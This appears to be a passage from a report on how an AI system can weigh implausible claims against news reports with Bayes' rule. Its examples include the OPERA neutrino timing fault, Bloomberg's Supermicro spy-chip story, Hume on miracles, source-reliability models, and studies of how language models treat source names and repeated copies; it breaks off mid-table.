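A report may also use a word in an unusual sense. In December 2022, an American laboratory announced a fusion experiment that gave out more energy than went in. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of light to the target, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The announcement was true because "in" meant the light that reached the target. An AI might have called the report false if it knew only about the 300 megajoules, or told users that fusion power stations were close if it didn't know about them.

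The system should restate the claim before judging it, but it shouldn't invent a charitable reading. If the magazine plainly describes a device that people can buy today, the system shouldn't interpret that as a plan for 2029.

### What an outlet's reputation covers

Good newspapers earn their reputations mainly on matters that reporters can check, such as what a minister said or how a vote went. With a technical claim, a reporter can often check only that an expert made it. If a newspaper quotes inventors accurately 98% of the time, but the inventors are right about their inventions 60% of the time, its stories about inventions will be right less than 60% of the time. A better newspaper might quote inventors more accurately, but it can't do much about the inventors' own errors unless it has someone test the inventions.

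A report's value as evidence also depends on how a false report could have come about. Suppose a newspaper misprints one winning lottery number in a hundred. The number it prints today had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet readers are right to believe it, because a misprint could have produced so many other numbers that it was unlikely to produce this one. Honest mistakes are usually scattered like this, but exaggerations tend toward impressive figures because a company looking for investors needs them. A false story about 40 liters a day is therefore much more likely than a false story about 0.4.

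An exaggerated press release often has a smaller truth behind it, which finding the original test may reveal. It is harder to detect when a reporter has been deceived. A reporter can describe a demonstration accurately without noticing a hidden hose, and further visits won't help if the company controls them all. Sometimes the reporter or a contributor makes the story up. The radio program *This American Life* retracted a 2012 episode about Apple's manufacturer Foxconn after finding that its main contributor had invented details, as Fleishman (2018) recalls in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*. Vivid detail doesn't rule out fabrication, since details are easy to invent.

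### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A report can also be false even when everyone involved is careful and honest. In September 2011, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced a measurement in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had been sending a beam of these particles, which pass through rock almost unhindered, 730 kilometers through the ground to a detector in Italy called OPERA. From more than 15,000 detections, the OPERA team calculated that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have.

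CERN's cautious press release, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, pointed out that the result conflicted with well-established laws and asked for independent measurements. Antonio Ereditato, the team's spokesman, said that many months of checks had found no fault in the equipment that could explain the result.

Newspapers correctly reported that the OPERA team had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, but there were strong reasons besides Einstein's theory to doubt that neutrinos do so. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had arrived within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they carried much less energy than the neutrinos from CERN.

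Random scatter alone would produce a result like OPERA's about once in five million tries. The probability of the report if the claim is false is higher than that, because the equipment can also be faulty. If one team in a hundred attempting such a difficult measurement has a hidden timing fault, and half of these faults make the particles look early, the probability is about 1 in 200. The likelihood ratio then can't be more than about 200.

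The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) describes such a fault. A time signal traveled from a GPS receiver on the surface through 8.3 kilometers of optical fiber to a clock underground. The team had measured the signal's delay in 2006 and 2007 and allowed for it, but when they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. A badly connected cable was letting too little light through, so the clock's electronics took longer to register each signal. The clock therefore ran late and recorded every arrival 73 nanoseconds too early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, partly canceled the first.

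The team had already repeated the measurement that autumn. This time CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, so that each neutrino could be matched to its pulse, and 20 neutrinos again arrived early. The repeat ruled out one possible error at CERN's end, but it relied on the same clock and cable in Italy. Physicists later dated the cable fault using cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector. The fault lasted from about August 2008 until December 2011, so it affected the repeat too.

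ICARUS, another detector in the same Italian laboratory, had its own timing system. It detected seven neutrinos from the same short pulses, and their travel times were consistent with the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because they didn't depend on OPERA's clock. By June 2012, CERN had reported that four experiments, including OPERA, measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light. In OPERA's corrected result, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and about 8 more from the equipment, so the result was consistent with no difference from the speed of light.

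In October 2011, an AI system could not have known about the cable, but it could still have told users that the measurement was real and that an undiscovered error was much more likely than a failure of relativity.

### Spy chips that nobody has produced

The OPERA team published its methods, so other physicists could look for the mistake. Readers of *Bloomberg Businessweek* had much less information to check in October 2018, when the magazine reported that Chinese military operatives had got spy chips the size of a grain of rice onto the main circuit boards of servers made by the Californian company Supermicro. According to the story, the chips gave spies a way into almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Axios reported in *Go deeper* (2018) that Supermicro's shares fell by more than half.

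Bloomberg told Fleishman that its reporters had spent more than a year on the story and conducted more than 100 interviews. It said 17 people, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed the tampering or other elements of the attacks. None of the companies accused Bloomberg of making anything up.

All three companies denied the story. A company has an obvious motive to deny a break-in, so a vague denial would have been weak evidence, but Apple's was specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip in any server, had never contacted the FBI about one, and was under no gag order. It also disputed details, such as how many Supermicro servers one of its subsidiaries had used, and guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver (a piece of software) on a single server. Apple then repeated the denial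 in a letter to Congress. If the story had been true, declining to comment would have been much safer. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, though officials might also say this to protect a secret investigation.

The engineering objections were about practicality, since nothing in physics prevents someone from hiding a chip on a circuit board. Vice's *The China stealth hacking report just took a major hit* reports that Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said the attack was possible but made no sense because spies had easier methods. He was also uneasy that Bloomberg's anonymous sources had confirmed exactly the hypothetical attack he had described to a reporter. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the story plausible but didn't believe it. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he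 argued that if spies had put chips on boards in large numbers, somebody would already have published a photograph of one.

A year later, in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019), FitzPatrick numbered the article's 17 sources, matched them to its claims, and asked what each could have known. Some seem to have known only ordinary things, such as that Amazon had ordered a security review of a company it wanted to buy. The three Apple insiders spoke of malicious chips, but he thinks they may have meant malicious software in the boards' firmware (the built-in code that runs the hardware). By his count, the core of the story rests on one or two people who had seen a report or pictures, and nobody in the article claims to have handled a chip. His matching is partly guesswork, since the article doesn't show which anonymous person said what, and he was an unhappy participant in it. Still, South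 China Morning Post's *Bloomberg's report of China hacking* also found that some key allegations came from single anonymous sources.

FitzPatrick thinks nobody lied. Officials had warned companies about possible chips, Apple had found bad firmware, and Amazon may have found counterfeit parts. These accounts could have merged into one story about spy chips as people repeated them. He can't prove this, but it shows how 17 honest sources could produce a false report.

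The podcaster Patrick Gray tried to confirm Bloomberg's Supermicro story and found a single source who backed it, someone he had known for about 15 years, who showed him photographs of a suspicious chip. According to the correction to Gray and Boileau's *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story*, the source later admitted that the photographs were of other equipment and that the Supermicro boards had contained no such chips. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an audit had found no malicious components, as Fleishman (2018) reported in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components*. The audit was useful evidence but not decisive, because Supermicro had hired the auditors.

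Bloomberg published a broader story on the subject in February 2021. Schneier noted in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* that it cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and monitored some Supermicro workers. According to Data Center Dynamics, the story also alleged that the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010, and it quoted technology workers who said that the FBI had briefed them. Those workers can testify that the FBI was suspicious, but not that it was right. Supermicro (2021) rejected the new story and quoted the National Security Agency, which said that it could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred.

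Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, found that the sequel still relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and didn't try to support the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg has never retracted the 2018 story, and no chip seems to have surfaced in the eight years since. Newer headlines about Supermicro can be mistaken for evidence that the story was right. In July 2026, a court in Taiwan detained two Supermicro employees, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*, explains that prosecutors were investigating the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China, not spy chips.

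The story also still appears in reference works. An older version of an entry on a cyber law website, Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, lists the breach as an incident. It includes the denials but cites Bloomberg's two stories for the core claims. A system that retrieved this entry together with the original article could mistake the entry for independent confirmation.

The claim that Apple and Amazon found spy chips is probably false. If almost 30 companies had received boards containing these chips, we would expect at least one chip, photograph or test report to have become public by now. The claim that American agencies investigated Supermicro has better support and could well be true. An AI can reach both conclusions only if it assesses each claim separately, rather than deciding whether to believe Bloomberg as a whole.

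### Estimating the two probabilities

We can estimate a likelihood ratio for the magazine's story, where the claim is that the device makes 40 liters a day without electricity or fuel.

If the claim is true, the company will want publicity, but many good inventions get none, so a reasonable guess for the probability of such a story is 0.5. If the claim is false, the probability is perhaps 0.01, meaning that one in a hundred companies whose devices fall well short of 40 liters would get such a story anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50.

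The table below splits the 0.01 by the ways a false story could arise, to show which checks would help. The figures are guesses. The last column is for a story in which the reporter personally weighed the water.

| How the false story arose | Story as published | Reporter weighed the water |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error, such as a wrong unit | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Exaggerated press release | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
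| Deception of the reporter | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Fabrication by the reporter | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.0035 |

With the weighing, the ratio rises to about 140. Few reporters would do the weighing, but that makes the story less likely by about the same factor whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out. If the claim is false, deception is now the most likely explanation for the story. A second weighing would add little, so it would be better to look for a hidden hose or have an independent laboratory test the device elsewhere.

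If the company is raising money this month, or the magazine regularly prints press releases almost unchanged, 0.05 might be fairer than 0.01, and the ratio would drop to 10. The figure should be lower for an outlet whose own engineers test the products it covers.

The 0.5 can change too. It would be higher if the device were already on sale in a region short of water, where reporters would be keen to write about it. It would be lower if the story lacked details that a true story would probably include, such as the device's size or the name of someone who uses one. If the company had supposedly sold the device for three years and no customer had ever described it, that would count against the claim in the same way as the missing spy chips.

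The ratio of 50 also depends on the exact claim. Suppose the question is whether a sealed device with one square meter facing the sky can make 40 liters, and the story doesn't give the device's size. The story could then be accurate about a large solar device even if the narrower claim is false. We earlier guessed a 10% chance that some device of this general kind makes 40 liters, so the probability of the story if the narrow claim is false is about 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. That lowers the ratio for the narrow claim to 0.5 / 0.059, or about 8.

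The energy calculation should not affect either probability. The structural prior already includes how impossible the claim seems, so if the system also reduced the 0.5 for that reason, it would count the same objection twice.

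## Combining the argument and the report with Bayes' rule

For the water device, the structural prior comes from the heat calculation, and the likelihood ratio comes from a guess at how often magazines print such stories when they are false. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about how to weigh a law of nature against a witness's testimony, and an AI system could make most of the mistakes they have accused each other of making.

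### Hume's test for miracles

In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked when anyone should believe a report of something that breaks a law of nature. He started from the principle that belief should be in proportion to the evidence. We trust witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports are usually true, and that some kinds of witness are better than others. Our confidence in laws of nature also comes from experience, which is uniform in their case, since nobody has ever seen a dead man return to life. A report of a miracle therefore sets our experience of witnesses against our experience of nature. We should believe whichever side has the stronger evidence, but with less confidence than if nothing had opposed it.

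Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the probability that this person was lying or deceived with the probability that the event had happened, and reject whichever was the greater miracle.

In the second half of the chapter, Hume argued that no actual report had come close to passing his test. He thought no miracle in history had enough witnesses of good sense, education and honesty. He also thought people enjoy surprise and wonder too much to be careful, and that believers may lie for a holy cause. He allowed exceptions in principle. If writers in every language agreed that the whole Earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, he would accept it. But if the entire court swore that Queen Elizabeth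 had died, spent a month in her grave and come back to rule for three more years, he would sooner believe it was a fraud.

Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, although he was wrong. The prince had seen water only in a hot country and assumed it behaves the same way everywhere. A language model makes the same kind of argument error when it treats an old record as a limit.

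### Bayes' rule in odds form

Hume had no formula for the weighing. The minister Thomas Bayes worked one out at about the same time, and his friend Richard Price published it in 1763. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

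Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives a medical example. Fred takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the wrong result one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Fred tests positive. His odds of having the condition were 1 to 999,999 before the test, and the likelihood ratio is 0.999 divided by 0.001, or 999. Multiplying gives odds of 1 to 1,001, so the chance that Fred has the condition is 1 in 1,002, far lower than most people would expect. Hume's test leads to the same conclusion without the arithmetic, because a wrong result (one in a thousand) is far less surprising than the condition (one in a million).

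Hume's modern critics give him little credit for this. Earman makes two main complaints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). The first is that Hume's account of how we learn from experience gives a well-confirmed law a probability of 1. A miracle then has a probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so the prince could never learn about ice and physicists could never discover an exception to a law. The second complaint is that Hume's famous test is empty. Earman reads it as advice not to believe a miracle until the evidence makes it more likely than not, which nobody in the eighteenth century disputed.

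On the first point, Millican seems to have the stronger case. In a 1761 letter, Hume wrote that proofs from experience come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one, which makes no sense if every proof has a probability of 1. Millican points out that Earman quoted the letter without that clause. On the second point, Millican argues that Hume was comparing the usual error rate of a kind of testimony with the rarity of a kind of event, as in Fred's case. That comparison is substantive, and people often get it wrong.

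*Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) also defends Hume, and opens with Aristotle's advice to look for only as much precision as the subject allows. That advice applies to the figures below, which are guesses and are useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

### The water device, one report at a time

Suppose the magazine's article describes a wardrobe-sized device that makes 40 liters of water a day without electricity or fuel, in a shaded courtyard in a town that never gets fog. These details rule out most of the ways around the heat calculation, but cold groundwater might run through the device without the article mentioning it. We can put the chance that the argument is flawed at 0.02, between the earlier figures for a sealed device and for the bare headline, and the chance that the claim is true in that case at 0.05. If the argument is sound, the chance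 that the claim is true is practically zero, so the structural prior is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

Before the story, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 999. The earlier estimate for the magazine gave a likelihood ratio of 50, so the odds after the story are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The claim is much more credible than before but still very probably false.

A technology website's rewrite of the article has a ratio of 1, so the probability does not change. Then a university laboratory with no ties to the company runs the device on its own premises for a month and gets 40 liters a day. If this test also has a ratio of 50, the odds become 2,500 to 999, a probability of about 71%.

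The last column of the table shows the results if the system ignores argument error and uses its calculated probability of one in a million as the prior.

| Evidence so far | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Magazine story (ratio 50) | 5% | 0.005% |
| Rewritten copy (ratio 1) | 5% | 0.005% |
| Independent test (ratio 50) | 71% | 0.25% |

After the magazine story, the two systems would give a user much the same advice, because at either 5% or 0.005% the device probably doesn't work. Their advice would differ once good evidence arrived. The system that ignored argument error would dismiss the university's result, and it would need three such tests to conclude that the device probably works. It is just as easy to overestimate the chance that the argument is flawed. If the system put that chance at 0.2, the prior would be 0.01, and the magazine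 story alone would raise the probability to about 34%, which is far too high for a story that anyone with a good press office could have obtained.

### The same prior with better evidence

Suppose the structural prior for the prime minister's arrest is also 0.001. Three newspapers have their own reporters in the capital, footage shows soldiers outside her residence, the defense minister has made a televised statement, and the prime minister has missed a public appearance without explanation. If this evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1, the odds that she was arrested become 10,000 to 999, or about 91%.

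The arrest and the device had the same prior probability, so the difference in their final probabilities comes entirely from the evidence. Thousands of people can see whether soldiers have surrounded a building, and a prime minister who is still free can end the rumor within the hour by appearing in public. Nobody outside the company can check the water device until the company hands one over.

A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is hard to reach, however, because evidence this good would have to turn up at most once in 10,000 such cases if there had been no arrest. If there is one chance in a thousand that the newspapers, the footage and the statement all come from a single hoax, the ratio can't be higher than 1,000, and the probability can't be higher than about 50%. In practice, the system should spend much more effort on whether the sources could all be wrong for the same reason than on how good each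 of them is.

### How much a crowd of witnesses can prove

Charles Babbage used this kind of multiplication against Hume in 1838. According to Earman, Babbage argued that if independent witnesses speak the truth more often than not, enough of them will outweigh any improbability. Suppose each witness is 1.5 times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. One such report barely changes the probability of a very unlikely event, but the ratios multiply, so 35 of them would make an event with a prior of one in a million more likely than not. Earman adds that the witnesses don't have to be truthful most of the time. Someone who would report the event 90% of the time if it happened, and 60% of the time if it didn't, also has a ratio of 1.5.

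The same reasoning would seem to support claims of alien abduction, which a great many people make and Earman doesn't believe. He considers setting the prior to zero, but then no evidence could ever change his mind, and setting it very low only means that it takes more witnesses to persuade him. Instead, he doubts that the witnesses are independent, since they have seen the same films and documentaries. He also doubts that they are any more likely to tell such stories if the abductions are real than if they aren't. A piece of a flying saucer would change his mind. Inventors of impossible machines have also had plenty of sincere witnesses, but they have lacked an instrument reading taken by someone other than the inventor.

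Millican adds, on Hume's behalf, that independent witnesses aren't enough, because we also have to know that they are independent. Even a small doubt about this can greatly lower the final probability. Suppose that the university laboratory always passes a device that works and passes one in fifty that don't, which gives the ratio of 50. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the laboratory relied on the company's own meter, which would show 40 liters in any case. The chance of a pass for a useless device rises from 0.02 to 0.118, the ratio falls to about 8.5, and the final probability is about 30% instead of 71%. More tests hardly help if they might all share the same fault. With a 10% chance that every later test relies on that meter, even a hundred of them can't raise the probability above a third.

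Reports that individually have a likelihood ratio of 1 provide no evidence, and combining them usually provides none either, since 1 × 1 = 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues for an exception when the reports agree on incidental details. If two unreliable visitors both mention a leak at the same corner of the tank, the agreement is hard to explain unless both had been there. But they would also agree if one had copied the other, so shared details help only when we can rule out copying.

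### Why people rightly believe lottery results

Price thought he had a counterexample to Hume. People believe a newspaper when it prints the winning number in a lottery, although that number was extremely unlikely to win and newspapers make mistakes. The philosopher Victor Reppert makes the same objection using the *Arizona Republic* as his example. Taken literally, Hume's theory would require the paper's readers to disbelieve every report that someone had won the lottery.

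Readers are right because a misprint could have produced any other number. With ten million tickets and one misprint in a hundred, the chance of the newspaper printing this number is 0.99 if the number won, and 0.01 ÷ 9,999,999, or about one in a billion, if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 990 million. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999,999 by this ratio gives odds of 99 to 1, so the reader should be 99% sure that the number won. The result would be the same if the lottery had only ten tickets.

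Price concluded that an event's improbability doesn't in itself weaken the testimony for it. On his view, a witness who is right nine times out of ten makes any event 90% probable, unless the witness has some motive to deceive. Earman uses a case worked out by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to show that this is wrong. A ball is drawn at random from a box in which one ball is white and the rest are black, and a witness who mistakes the color one time in ten says that it was white. With two balls in the box, the chance that it was white is 90%, as Price would expect. With a thousand balls, it is 1 in 112. Adding black balls makes white draws rarer while the witness still mistakes black for white at the same rate, so a larger share of the reports of white are mistakes.

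Reports of impossible devices are like the box of balls, because nearly all false stories about them contain the same claim, that the device works. We put the chance of such a story at 0.01 for the water device, and that chance is no lower for a device that would have to break a law of physics. The sealed power box from the start of the report might have a prior of one in ten billion, but a false story about it would be about as easy to publish as one about the water device. Only the exact figure in a story is like a lottery number, and an article is no less believable because it gives 40 liters a day rather than 39 or 41.

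McGrew (2025) makes the same distinction in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*. Suppose a neighbor says she met June walking a collie called Daisy. Her report is improbable because it is very specific, but any equally specific report of whom she met would be improbable too, so this is no reason to doubt her. If she says Daisy was an elephant, we do have reason to doubt her, because that type of event is improbable.

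Motives can make even a lottery report doubtful. Suppose the clerk who announces the result owns a ticket, and one clerk in a thousand would cheat. If she announces her own number, the likelihood ratio is only about 1,000 instead of 990 million, and the chance that she really won is about 1 in 10,000. McGrew works through a milder case with a hundred tickets, in which the announcer usually tells the truth but her brother has threatened her to make her name his ticket. If she names his ticket, the chance that it won is about 8%, but if she names another, against her own interest, the chance that it won is about 83%. A company that is raising money has a motive to report success, as the clerk does. A competitor who tests the water device and admits that it works is more like the announcer who defies her brother, so its report deserves much more weight than the magazine's.

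Millican accepts that lottery-style cases defeat Hume's test as he worded it. His example is a radio announcement that a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon had won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if the BBC got one such announcement in twenty wrong, which is far more often than a race like that happens, listeners were right to believe it. Millican proposes comparing the probability of the event with the probability of getting this particular report if the event didn't happen. For rare events, that is very nearly what Bayes' rule requires. For the water device, the probability of the magazine's story if the claim is false is 0.01, which is higher than the claim's prior probability of 0.001, so the story isn't enough to justify believing the claim.

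### What an implausible claim does to trust in its source

So far the magazine's reliability has been a fixed number. But a reader who sees the story about the water device will probably also think less of the magazine, and the mathematics supports this. The usual model comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In its simplest form, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and we don't know which. A reliable source reports a claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable one makes the claim with some fixed probability that has nothing to do with the truth. Each report then changes two things at once, the probability of the claim and the probability that the source is reliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the equations. The one for trust is:

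P(reliable after the report) = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Here h is the structural prior of the claim, r is the probability we gave the source of being reliable before we saw the report, and a is the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim whether or not it is true. For the water device, h is 0.001. Suppose we gave the magazine a 50% chance of being reliable on inventions, and that an unreliable magazine would print this story 2% of the time. The probability of the story is 0.51 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false, almost the same as in the earlier estimate. The claim's probability rises from 0.1% to about 5%, as before, and our trust in the magazine falls from 50% to about 5%.

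Trust in the source falls if h, the probability that the claim is true, is smaller than a, the probability that an unreliable source would make it, and rises if h is larger. In a fair lottery the two are equal, so announcing a winning number doesn't change how much we should trust the newspaper.

Now suppose a second magazine of the same quality sends its own engineer and reports the same thing. The probability of the claim rises to about 72%, and trust in the first magazine rises from 5% to about 71%, higher than where it began. Two unreliable magazines would both print this story only 4 times in 10,000, so their agreement suggests they have seen something real. People seem to reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that participants trusted a source less after it reported something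 unlikely, then trusted it more as other sources confirmed the report. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same bad school. However, *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* found that people consistently give corroborating reports less weight than Bayes' rule would.

Agreement can even make a strange claim more credible than an ordinary one, which *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of the same book, calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two strangers arrive separately from a town that has an ostrich farm, and each has a 50% chance of being reliable. If both blame their lateness on a traffic accident, with a prior of 10%, and unreliable people give that excuse half the time, the probability that it is true is 50%. If both blame an ostrich in the road, with a prior of 1%, and unreliable people give that excuse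 2% of the time, the probability is 96%, because two unreliable people are very unlikely to both give such an unusual excuse. But people who promote machines that need no fuel all make much the same claim, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence.

McGrew objects that the model assumes sources are either perfectly reliable or unconnected to the truth, when hardly any real source is perfectly reliable and unreliable ones usually track the truth to some degree. Her own model drops those assumptions and still shows trust falling and recovering. In one of her examples, the chance that a witness told the truth falls from 83% to 56% when the witness names an unlikely ticket. A second, independent witness who names the same ticket then raises it to more than 99%, because a mistaken second witness could have named any of 99 tickets. Merdes and colleagues point out that the basic version of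 Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot represent a source that is consistently wrong. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson can, but it counts a source's report as evidence for the opposite if the source is initially distrusted enough.

An AI system that adjusts its trust in sources can also easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose it lowers its trust in the magazine to 5% because of the water story, then uses this lower figure to decide how much weight to give the same story. The likelihood ratio falls from 51 to 3.5 and the probability of the claim from 5% to about 0.35%, although no new evidence has arrived. The system should apply the lower figure to the magazine's next story instead. Merdes and colleagues describe a related problem in which a system updates both its trust in a source and the probability of a claim after each report, then treats the two as independent. Its conclusions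 can then depend on the order in which the reports arrive. It is safer to collect the reports on a claim and weigh them together.

McGrew also warns against using this mathematics to excuse confirmation bias. If a system marks down every source that contradicts it and never checks which of them were right, it will end up trusting only the sources that agree with it. The prince would have come to distrust accurate witnesses this way, because people who had been to Russia in winter would have told him that water freezes.

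### Deciding what to do with 5%

People can act on a claim without being certain of it. Earman notes that many of Hume's more sophisticated opponents, including early members of the Royal Society, had given up on certainty. They aimed for something like proof beyond reasonable doubt, and settled for less when they couldn't get it. How much less is reasonable depends on the stakes. If acting on a false claim would lose L, and acting on a true one would gain G, then the expected gain from acting exceeds the expected loss when the claim's probability is higher than L / (L + G).

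Say a town can buy the water device for $10,000. If it works, the town saves $40,000 on trucked water, a net gain of $30,000. The town breaks even on average if the probability that the device works is 10,000 / 40,000, or 25%. It should therefore buy the device at a probability of 71% but not at 5%.

The threshold for acting on a report can also be very low. Before the arrest has much confirmation, a single newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 22 to 1 would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 2%. If a user in the capital is deciding whether to go to the office, and walking into a street full of soldiers would be 200 times as bad as wasting an afternoon at home, the threshold for staying home is about 0.5%. Since 2% is above that threshold, the system should suggest staying home while saying plainly that there has probably been no coup.

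By the same calculation, a test is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. At 5%, the independent test could do that. There is a 4.8% chance that the device works and passes, which is worth about $1,430 to the town on average, and a 1.9% chance that it passes without working, which costs about $190 on average. The town should therefore be willing to pay up to about $1,240 for the test. If the town had started from one in a million, even a pass would raise the probability to only 0.25%, far below the 25% needed to change the decision. The test would then be a waste of money, so overconfidence in an argument also makes checking the argument seem pointless.

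An AI system can often get more evidence in seconds by running another search or reading the original test report. It should do this whenever the probability is near a threshold the user might care about, or when the argument depends mostly on a single assumption, as with the groundwater. It can stop when the new pages are copies of the old ones.

The system usually doesn't know what the user stands to lose. One person asking about the water device is curious, another is about to invest a pension, and the same probability should lead them to different decisions. That is a good reason to state the probability instead of just calling the story true or false. After the magazine story and its copies, but before the laboratory test, a good answer might read:

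> The magazine reports that a wardrobe-sized device makes 40 liters of water a day from the air, without electricity or fuel. I doubt it. Water gives off a lot of heat when it condenses, and a surface of that size cooled only by the sky could collect about 2 liters a day at best. The device would need another way to shed the heat, such as cold groundwater, and the article doesn't mention one. I'd put the chance that the claim is true at roughly 5%. The other articles I found all repeat this one. A month-long test by a laboratory with no ties to the company, using its own scales and checking for hidden cables and pipes, would be much stronger evidence. I wouldn't buy one or invest before then.

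The answer includes the report, the constraint, a probability, the evidence that would settle most of the doubt, and how the argument could be wrong. It uses "roughly" because the probability depends on the ratio assigned to the report. With a ratio of 10, for a magazine that prints press releases almost unchanged, the probability would be 1%, and with a ratio of 140, for a reporter who weighed the water, it would be 12%. Any of these figures would justify the same advice. If the laboratory test comes back positive, the system should say that it now thinks the device probably works, name the test that changed the estimate, and explain that there is still about a 30% chance that something is wrong with the test or the device.

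## How language models weigh sources and implausible claims

A language model doesn't weigh reports with Bayes' rule unless asked to. Researchers find out what affects its answers by changing one thing in the prompt at a time, such as the source's name, the number of copies of a report or the claim itself. When they write that a model "prefers" a source, they mean only that the source's name makes the model more likely to give that source's answer.

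### Preferences among kinds of source

The effect of a source is easiest to isolate when the model can't know the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) therefore uses invented people, buildings and companies. Each of its 7,440 pairs consists of two tables that describe the same fictional thing but give different, about equally plausible values for one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers first showed a model both tables without sources and recorded the probability it gave to each value. Then they named a source for each table and measured the change. If the probability of the first value rises from 50% to 60% when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 points. The sources were fictional too, so no real outlet's reputation could affect the result.

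In a test of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

This ranking is sensible for a date of birth, since a civil registry should be more reliable than a stranger on the internet. It works less well when an individual is the expert. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that ranked sources only by kind would wrongly favor *Pravda*.

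Declining to choose is often reasonable when two values are equally plausible and there is little else to go on. But when the researchers left out the sources and added the option "can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%. Asking a model directly which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will favor. In 38 of 195 such comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables.

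Li and colleagues compared assertions from users with assertions from documents, and the documents had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen this effect. The Llama models gave users slightly more weight than documents before that stage and less weight after it. When the researchers replaced a bare assertion of the answer with a sentence that fitted the details of the question, users and documents became almost equally influential, and the models relied less on their own knowledge. News articles are nearly always fluent and specific, so the label on an article may matter less in practice than it does in experiments with bare tables.

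### Repetition counted as confirmation

Schuster and colleagues then repeated the weaker source's table. Given one table from a government agency and identical tables from two social media users, all 13 models switched to the users' value. The repetition moved the probabilities by 34 points on average. This could have been a reasonable response to a second witness, so the researchers tried two variations. When they printed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government's value. When they printed it twice under one user's name, the shift was 30 points, and the models switched again. The shift therefore came mostly from the repeated text, not the second witness. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

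Copies are common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. This figure is a lower bound because the sample left out many of the matching articles and the software couldn't detect copies that a language model had reworded. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

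They also tested how four models respond to copies. The claims were false statements about invented people, reported by invented outlets, and each model had to judge them true or false. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims. Without any report, each accepted at most 1% of them.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
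|---|---|---|---|---|
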